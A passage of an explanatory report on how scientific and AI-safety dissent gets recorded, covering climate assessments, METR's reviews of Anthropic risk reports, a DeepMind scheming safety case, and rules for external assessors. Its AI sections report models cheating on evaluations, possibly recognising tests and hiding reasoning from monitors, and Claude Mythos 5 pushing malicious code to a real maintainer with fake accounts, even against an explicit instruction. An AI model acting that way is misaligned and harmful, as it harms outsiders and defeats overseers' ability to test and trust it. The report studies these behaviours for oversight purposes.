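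In 2019 Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer and three colleagues published a more formal elicitation about the ice sheets alone. A co-author compares its results with the IPCC's in the magazine Resources:

| Rise from ice sheets by 2100 if emissions stay high | IPCC, 2013 | Elicitation, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 19 cm | 49 cm |
| Top of the likely range | 35 cm | 102 cm |

Bamber and colleagues used a test to decide how much weight each expert should get, whereas in the earthquake studies the organisers and the panel judge how much weight an unusual view deserves. They asked each expert extra questions from the expert's own field, with answers that the researchers could check, and gave more weight to people whose stated ranges contained the truth about as often as they should. Only about 40% of the experts passed the statistical test. This method protects a lone expert from colleagues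 who dislike the answer. However, someone who is well calibrated on questions with known answers may still be wrong about an ice sheet in 2100.

For the year 2300 and 5°C of warming, the 90% range ran from a 9-centimetre fall in sea level to a 9.7-metre rise. Bamber and colleagues also found that experts had become less certain since 2013, mostly because of the fast-moving ice that the IPCC had left out in 2007. If a government had put off its sea defences until the experts agreed, several years of research would have left them further from agreement than when it started waiting.

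The researchers recommended that planners consider a total sea-level rise of more than two metres this century, but their advice isn't evidence that anyone built higher sea walls. A city can use the elicitation to estimate how likely a two-metre rise is, but residents and officials still have to decide whether avoiding a 5% chance of it is worth the money.

### Doubt as a method

In the sea-level dispute, the people who wanted disagreement published thought the danger was greater than the official figure suggested. Defenders of a single finding usually worry that dissent will be used to make a danger look smaller, and past cases support that worry. Tobacco companies spent decades paying for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. Fossil fuel companies and groups that opposed climate rules later used similar methods to cast doubt on global warming.

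O'Reilly describes how governments can use the IPCC's candour in this way. At the meeting to approve a 2021 summary, Saudi Arabia's delegation repeatedly challenged statements that lacked a formal confidence rating or a number, and often urged others to delete them. It objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate. The delegates settled on a version that named the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the whole climate system. Germany's delegation argued several times that a statement of fact doesn't need a rating. The IPCC had created the ratings to be honest about uncertainty, but O'Reilly thinks the Saudi delegation used them to slow the meeting and raise doubts.

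If the IPCC actively encouraged minority reports, a government like this could ask for one on every contested line, and companies could quote them with the IPCC's name attached. The scientists who want the IPCC to speak with a single voice have reason to worry, because they have watched people use much weaker material against regulation.

### The 2025 report and the endangerment finding

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions and for most other federal climate rules, according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*.

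In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists who doubted mainstream findings, known as the Climate Working Group, to write a report on the effects of greenhouse gases. Around the same time, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*, 2026). The group met in secret at least 18 times. Emails show that its job was to supply the EPA with a scientific record for the repeal (Guillén and Chemnick, *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, 2026). The EPA says it "did not engage at all" with the group.

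The Energy Department released the report on 29 July, the same day the EPA proposed repealing the endangerment finding. The EPA argued mainly that the law didn't allow the finding. Its fallback argument was that there was "insufficient reliable information" to keep the finding, and it based this heavily on a draft of the five scientists' report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*.

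Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University led 85 climate scientists in a review that called the report "not scientifically credible", and 114 public health researchers sent the EPA their own rebuttal. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* describes one objection, from the epidemiologist Kristie Ebi. She said the five had correctly cited her research showing that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide, but had left out her results on nutrition. At double the carbon dioxide, wheat and rice lost about 10% of their protein and 30% of their B vitamins. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine also reviewed the science and concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

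Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, from which Congress partly exempted the National Academy in 1997. The act requires public meetings and a balance of viewpoints, according to S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025). In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the act covered the Energy Department's climate working group but refused an emergency order against the group, according to Mealey's' *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). The government later stopped contesting the claim that it had broken transparency law, and Young ordered the department to hand over the group's records, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working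 group*.

Young gave his main ruling on 30 January 2026. The department hadn't denied failing to hold open meetings or to assemble a balance of views, and he wrote that the violations were "now established as a matter of law", according to Lisa Friedman of The New York Times. He ruled on how the department had set up the group, not on whether its science was right.

Two weeks later the EPA repealed the finding anyway. It concluded in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that the Clean Air Act doesn't let it regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. It added that such regulation would be futile, since even eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would barely affect global temperatures. It dropped the scientific argument, and said in a footnote that "in light of concerns raised by some commenters" it was not relying on the five scientists'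 report for any part of the decision. Dessler thinks the EPA left the report out because it "couldn't defend it in court".

The case is therefore weak evidence that published dissent brings down regulation. The administration wanted the repeal and eventually justified it without the dissent. The report may have helped politically in the six months before the final rule, but nobody has measured that. The EPA still got some benefit from the report. It wrote that its legal reading left it unable to "resolve remaining scientific controversies", so it could keep describing the science as controversial without having to defend the report.

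The report may still matter in court. In July 2026 states, cities and campaign groups complained that the EPA had first based its futility argument on the five scientists' draft, then replaced that draft with an analysis the public had never seen. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, quotes the complaint in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, calls it trivial and accuses the challengers of stalling. By mid-August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?, a blog that also takes the EPA's side.

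This episode gives some support to people who favour a single finding. The official assessments contained no signed dissent that the EPA could quote, so the administration had to commission one. It broke the law in doing so, and the resulting report became such a liability that the EPA abandoned it. But an official dissent would have been published with the majority's reply. And the law that stopped the five scientists' report requires openness and balance, which is closer to what advocates of publication want.

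### Where to draw the line

The IPCC's rules on minority views and the Energy Department's report both put scientific dissent into an official document. They differ in almost everything else:

| | A minority view under IPCC rules | The Energy Department's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Elected scientific officers, who must aim for a range of views | The Energy Secretary, who chose five critics |
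| Who checks the draft | Outside experts, then experts and governments | Nobody independent, according to Dessler |
| Where the majority's view appears | In the same report | Largely missing, according to critics |
| What outsiders can see | Drafts, comments and replies, after publication | Internal records, after a court order |

The five scientists were entitled to publish their opinions, but the department presented the views of a selected minority as if they were the assessment. If the same text had appeared as a signed minority statement in the National Climate Assessment, readers would have known that it was the view of five people out of several hundred, and could have read the reply.

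That distinction is useful but doesn't settle every case. Credentials don't help much either, because Menton describes the five as among the top people in their field, and even Dessler calls them "the gold standard of climate skepticism" and credible scientists. A critic could also call the IPCC's authors a selected group, since the IPCC chooses them from lists that governments supply.

Balance is hard to define as well. A panel with equal numbers on each side would repeat the false balance that climate scientists complain about in the press, while one that mirrored expert opinion might contain no dissenters. A small panel can leave out even a substantial minority by chance. About 12 of the 90 sea-level experts in the survey feared a very large rise, and a panel of five drawn at random from those 90 would include none of the 12 about 48% of the time.

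In 2007, Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that "competing teams of experts" might write short reports on special risks. An official could describe five hand-picked critics as such a team, which makes the two harder to distinguish. But a fair competition would need a second team with the same resources and access to the regulator, and in 2025 the White House was dismissing the people best placed to form one.

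Somebody also has to decide which minority views to include. IPCC authors have to record those that are "scientifically or technically valid", and in practice the people judging validity will mostly belong to the majority. Without such a filter, anyone with a grievance could demand to have it published. But most researchers had discounted the reactions that caused the ozone hole, so an assessment that recorded only what they took seriously would have left out the correct explanation.

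## Disagreements already published about frontier AI models

Frontier AI developers usually decide who reviews their safety arguments and how much those reviewers can see. Most of the published disagreements concern Anthropic, because it has invited METR to criticise its risk reports since 2025. The number of published objections to a company's models therefore depends heavily on how much criticism the company allows, and is a poor guide to which models are most dangerous.

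### The 2025 pilot

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. After considering nine ways this could happen, the company concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It released two critiques alongside the report, one from an internal team that stress-tests such arguments and one from METR. Both accepted the conclusion but doubted parts of the reasoning. Anthropic's writers rejected some criticisms and thought more discussion might have settled others, but they published without waiting for consensus.

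Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR mostly agreed. Its main objection was that hiding a bad motive might be a simple task. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic expected any harmful plans to appear in that text. But training might teach a model to recognise a test and behave well in it without writing anything down. Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, would then be weaker evidence than they seemed. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

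METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. Such a penalty could teach a model to leave them out of its written reasoning while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that such penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that they might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had missed this error, and outsiders could not have found it from the public report.

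The checking had limits. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the answers. The reviewers accepted many other statements without checking them, and acknowledged that their methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

An earlier draft of the review contained six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The published version has three significant objections and nine minor ones, and some of those are new. At least 11 of the original 23 objections were therefore dropped during private discussions, and the published review doesn't list them. Readers get a better report, but they can't see how much of the improvement came from METR.

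### Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR published one review of Anthropic's original sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and another of a revised version. It listed the objections it had dropped and told readers to rely on the first review.

Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* raises two major objections to the evidence. The first is that the alignment tests may not have been sensitive enough. METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed and suspected there was more. It also thought the model might recognise artificial scenarios as tests. While measuring the models' capabilities, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, though it hadn't checked the two in the same way. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus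 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the tests.

METR's other major objection is that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could *not* do. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three of them had originally thought it likely, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

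METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is evidence, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model, and it is little evidence about slow or hidden harms. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance that a model has a dangerous flaw at 2%. If such a flaw would cause a visible incident within a few weeks half the time, a few quiet weeks cut the estimate to about 1%. If it would do so only one time in ten, the estimate falls only to 1.8%. Several of the dangers in Anthropic's report are slower ones, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. METR gave no figures, so readers can't tell how much of its confidence came from those weeks.

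Anthropic received METR's draft on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March. In response, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had looked for the source of dangerous goals mainly in one stage of training, although they could also arise in others. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce such goals. But both major objections remained, and METR was still "uncertain" about the model's ability to hide its goals. Anthropic had enough time in those six days to improve its arguments, but probably not to design and run better tests.

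### Automated research

In a separate report that February, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. METR reviewed that section in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, which METR thought had too few participants and too coarse a choice of answers. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

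METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. A regulator who compared only the two conclusions would miss that METR had rejected Anthropic's analysis, and would think an outside assessor had confirmed it. This matters for the next model because, if METR's tests begin to show that a model can do the research, Anthropic's survey will give no independent reason for reassurance.

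METR also reviewed a revised draft of the section. It expected Anthropic to publish similar changes, but still did not think the draft adequately supported the section's conclusion.

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company also had less confidence in its rating for automated research, because its models now scored too high on its best tests for the results to show the models' limits. METR had complained in March about the lack of evidence on those limits. But by August Anthropic also had more capable models and had disclosed several serious incidents, so METR's criticism may have had little to do with the new ratings.

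A higher risk rating did not automatically bring more outside scrutiny. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have asked for an external review of the August report but hadn't.

### The DeepMind safety case

The six outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had much less help from the developer than METR had. Before they started, DeepMind gave them only a clarification of its main claim. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, they object to most of the important parts of DeepMind's argument.

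They couldn't work out what the safety case covered. The main claim sounded broad, but the argument seemed to deal only with a model pursuing its own aims. DeepMind did not say whether the claim also covered a person misusing a scheming model, or a model making an honest mistake. It said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. An error could do far more damage across Google than in a few teams, so the evidence would have to be much stronger. DeepMind also did not define "severe harm".

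Their most important objection is to the premise that a model would need the stealth of a very skilled human to cause severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind said it supported this with "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy. They cited the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents against the premise. They also argued that AI systems differ from employees in important ways, since a model works faster than a person, can produce more than people have time to check, and may make the same mistake in many places at once.

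The reviewers also thought the test results supported a narrower claim than the one DeepMind made. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack stealth in real use. DeepMind also hadn't shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests.

The gaps are serious if DeepMind relied on the safety case to approve the model for deployment. The reviewers could not tell whether it had, but they judged the case by the standard for such a decision. If the case was only exploratory research, DeepMind could reasonably reply that a first attempt needn't define every term or settle every doubt. DeepMind doesn't appear to have said publicly how it used the case or published a revised one.

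### Access and independence

In return for private access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, which could then check METR's reviews before publication. For the March 2026 review, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR disclosed this and said it wanted to end such vetoes. For its later report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let the companies decide which private evidence METR could disclose but gave them no editorial control.

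| Review | What reviewers had beyond public documents | What the developer could do to the review |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, answers to questions | Check it for confidential material |
| METR on Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Request redactions or veto publication |
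| Six outsiders on Gemini 2.5 Pro (April 2026) | A clarification of the main claim | Comment on a draft |
| METR on four companies (2026) | Internal models and their written reasoning, private evidence | Withhold private evidence |

Anthropic did not use its veto in March. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. A veto could still distort the published record, because blocked reviews never appear in it. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was doing the review, so people would have noticed if none had come out. Other developers could easily adopt the same safeguard.

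The DeepMind reviewers could write what they liked but had to spend much of their time reconstructing information the company may already have had. They say that with closer contact, they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing analysis before going further. METR's access also meant that fewer of its objections were just misunderstandings. In March, for example, it withdrew a few points after Anthropic explained its results privately.

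METR judged that Anthropic had good reasons for all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, and said the missing material had not greatly influenced its conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they can at least rely on METR, which has seen the full text and has no product to sell.

### Two accounts of the Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to investigate its own test as well as a company's model. In July 2026 it gave several models hacking challenges on a simulated network. It deliberately let them use the internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* on 4 August that a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 attempts.

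In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, then used fake accounts to press for its approval. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI said its own "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had partly enabled the behaviour, according to The Record.

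AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. A few researchers from each had read the unredacted records, and the two groups had discussed their findings. The analyses agree on the basic facts, but their figures differ because they count different models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 attempts by Mythos 5 alone. AISI's figure of 10 in 122 covers every model it tested.

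In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the maintainer was part of the simulation. They recreated the moment before the attack, this time with every response simulated, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Even with 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. In a further 25 trials, they added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three.

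They concluded that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", accepting bad arguments that let it continue its task. Anthropic had reached a similar view of Mythos 5 after investigating other incidents. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations also agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did much better.

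In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Anthropic and AISI differ on why the newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often.

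If Mythos 5.1 is no better than Mythos 5 when it doesn't suspect a test, so it attacks 60% of the time, and never attacks when it does suspect one, it would have to suspect a test in about 99.5% of runs to get an overall attack rate of 0.3%. Such a high proportion suggests that better training explains at least part of the drop. This isn't conclusive, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, as METR had warned about Opus 4.

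Anthropic says training may have helped, and AISI says it can't be confident that it did. These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, but a regulator would draw different lessons from them. If training explains the improvement, the newer models should also be safer in ordinary use, but if awareness explains it, they may be no safer, and this kind of test has become less useful.

Researchers could settle the question by running tests that the models can't distinguish from real work, or by searching records of ordinary use for similar behaviour. Anthropic is better placed than AISI to search those records, and it also has the details of how it trained the models, which Järviniemi and colleagues say they lacked. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

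### What changed afterwards

No published objection appears to have stopped, delayed or altered the release of a model. Most were published too late to do so. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks when METR finished its review, and the review of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety case came out in April 2026, ten months after DeepMind published its description of the model.

GPT-6 Astra is a better test because AISI examined it before OpenAI released it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues put its rate at 32%, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still released the model. It may have had reason to discount the result, because GPT-6 Astra may have treated the exercise as a game. In 89% of runs, the model wrote that the responses it was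 receiving were fabricated. OpenAI may also have relied on safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test.

The Mythos 5 incident drew a political response, but the disagreement over how to interpret it did not. Two days after AISI first disclosed the attack, US congressman Ted Lieu said it made passing his AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year more urgent, according to Forkast. AISI and Anthropic published their different explanations more than two months later. There is no sign that any regulator or investor has acted on METR's reviews or the DeepMind review.

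Press coverage also focused on the incident and who was to blame. Scientific American found that outside experts disagreed about AISI's conduct. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that it had needed better monitoring. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies".

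AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its work, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic describes similar improvements to its containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside evaluators, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both organisations were responding to the incidents and would probably have made these changes even if they had agreed about everything else.

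The 2025 pilot shows the clearest link between an outside objection and a change to how a company builds its models. METR recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' written reasoning. Anthropic has said its work with METR and the internal critics supported changes to its training, including some meant to keep that reasoning honest and easy to monitor. But METR raised the issue privately, before either side had published anything, so the case is better evidence for outside review than for publication. Anthropic knew throughout that METR's review would be public, which may have made it more careful about answering, but nobody has tested this by comparing public reviews with confidential ones.

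## What AI rules require about dissent

Rules on dissent are newer and patchier for frontier AI than for drug approval or climate assessment. The AI rules differ on whether anyone must record assessors' disagreement, who can see it, and whether anyone must respond to it.

| Rule | Must anyone record disagreement? | Who sees it? | Must anyone answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel on AI | No provision for minority views | The public sees the panel's opinions, minus anything confidential | No |
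| Anthropic: staff feedback on a risk report | Yes | Executives, the board and the company's trust | No |
| Anthropic: full external review | Yes | The public | No |
| OpenAI: dissent to a safety case | Yes | The training team and senior leaders | Yes, the training team |

### The EU's panel of experts

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 60 experts to it in June 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out how the panel works.

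The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a specific risk across the EU or is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert lets the Commission demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes.

An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, which on a panel of 60 means 31. If only 30 experts think a model is dangerous, there is no alert, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish their view or even write it down. Members who don't vote in effect count against the alert, so if 40 vote and 30 are in favour, it still fails. The panel may also adopt a "silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. If it used one for alerts, members who didn't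 reply would help an alert pass.

The Commission justifies the majority rule by citing an alert's possible consequences for the company. Those consequences are a good reason to stop a few alarmed experts from issuing an alert, but a much weaker reason to leave the AI Office unaware that half the panel wanted one.

Smaller groups have some influence. Three members can ask for a public hearing to gather evidence, though the chair may refuse. A third of the panel, or 20 members, can authorise a request for a developer's documents, but only the member leading the task and up to two contributors may see them. If the panel then voted for an alert based on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 supporters would not have read them. Some disagreement in such a vote might come from unequal access to the evidence, which the vote count wouldn't show.

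The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would disclose trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Unlike EU law on medicines, the regulation doesn't mention minority views. An outvoted AI expert could write an article instead, but would have to leave out confidential information, which might be the whole basis for the objection. The Commission can dismiss an expert who discloses it.

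The panel's rules of procedure could add a right to publish dissent. The regulation requires these rules to be public, but they don't appear on the European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026. The experts adopt the rules by majority vote, but only if the secretariat proposes and agrees to them. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research service, so the experts need the consent of the office they advise.

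On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models and on whether people can still monitor what models do. The Commission's page lists the subjects but not what the experts said or whether they agreed. The duty to publish covers opinions and recommendations, so a discussion that produces neither may go unpublished.

The AI Office has two weeks to deal with a request for documents or an alert from the panel. If it refuses a request from 20 experts, it must give the panel its reasons. Oddly, the regulation doesn't require an explanation if the Office closes an alert without acting on it, even when 31 experts think a model is dangerous.

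### Auditors under the White House accord

The US federal government relies on voluntary promises. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point self-regulatory plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted the five listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

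None of the five deadlines concerns publishing an audit. A company could receive an auditor's report rejecting its main safety claim and keep it private without missing a deadline. The board committee might ask to see the report, but the commitments Stan lists don't require it to. For now, whether the public learns of an auditor's disagreement depends mostly on the company's policy and its contract with the auditor.

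### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats objections from staff and from outsiders differently. Under version 3.4, in force since July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Before approving a report, it must ask employees to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Their feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough, then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

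The trustees can therefore read objections that the executives overruled, which gives staff some protection against a manager who would rather hide a problem. The trustees normally read these objections after the decision, but the board and the trust must approve the report themselves when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

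Anthropic doesn't have to publish the staff feedback or reply to it. It must give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, but the policy doesn't mention giving them the feedback. The company did publish an internal team's critique with its 2025 pilot report.

A full external review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the scaling officer, the board and the trust can each decide whether a report is significantly redacted.

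Requiring both conditions makes some sense, because any expert can criticise a report that leaves out nothing important. But the capability threshold is very high and concerns only AI research. A model could fall below it and still help people make biological weapons. Anthropic could then redact the key evidence about that model without having to commission a review.

The trust can fill this gap by requesting a review of any risk report, a power that Anthropic gave it in April 2026. The trust also approves the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. However, reviews that the trust requests can be private, so a serious disagreement might reach only the trustees and the company.

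In a full review, reviewers must say whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims, and why. They must also judge the redactions and say whether the missing material matters to their disagreements. They may not reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

Reviewers get the report within a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. Their objections could appear about five weeks after the board saw the report, which covers models already in public use. Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and the trust consider a report. That would matter more than a longer review, because the trustees would have the objections while they could still press the executives to change course.

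The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to answer a reviewer. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. This check doesn't cover the substance of the company's decisions, so Anthropic could pass it without answering a reviewer's most serious objection.

All of this is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the changes. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. One version strengthened external review by giving the trust its new power, but a later version could weaken it just as quickly. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the risk reports when they were introduced but said they still relied largely on the company's self-reporting.

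### OpenAI's internal dissents

OpenAI goes further than Anthropic by requiring its training teams to respond to the dissent written for each safety case. The people who know the most about a training run therefore have to address the objection while they can still change or stop the run. But the September 2026 guidelines that call for this are an early version. OpenAI says it expects them to evolve and is still working on a framework to codify them.

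The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers decisions about releasing models. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* revealed the committee's requests to delay a model, which may be the most important kind of disagreement in the whole system.

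OpenAI says this document overlaps with the governance framework it wrote for California and EU law, but that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An assessor could agree with the company under one definition and disagree under the other. Anyone publishing a dissent would therefore need to specify which document it is about.

### What outside assessors may publish

Contracts with outside assessors often matter more than the general policies, and their terms changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report under an older arrangement that let the company veto or redact the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed no conclusions during its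 checks. Anthropic's policy would not allow a veto over a full external review, and METR expects different terms in future.

By then Anthropic had announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Trusted outsiders can examine the material and tell the public what they conclude.

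The first results show how much readers must take on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

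That table is useful because readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Other experts could help most with this evidence, but they can't see it. If METR and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from it, outsiders would know that they disagreed but have little basis for deciding between them.

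OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people to work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anybody would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Another partner, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings.

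Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms in more detail. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

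One of the terms limits what Apollo can publish about dissent among OpenAI's staff. Apollo may not publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues had doubts about a safety test before the company relied on it. Apollo could rerun the test and publish the results, but it probably couldn't prove that the colleagues had doubts, so it would need OpenAI's confirmation to report them. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

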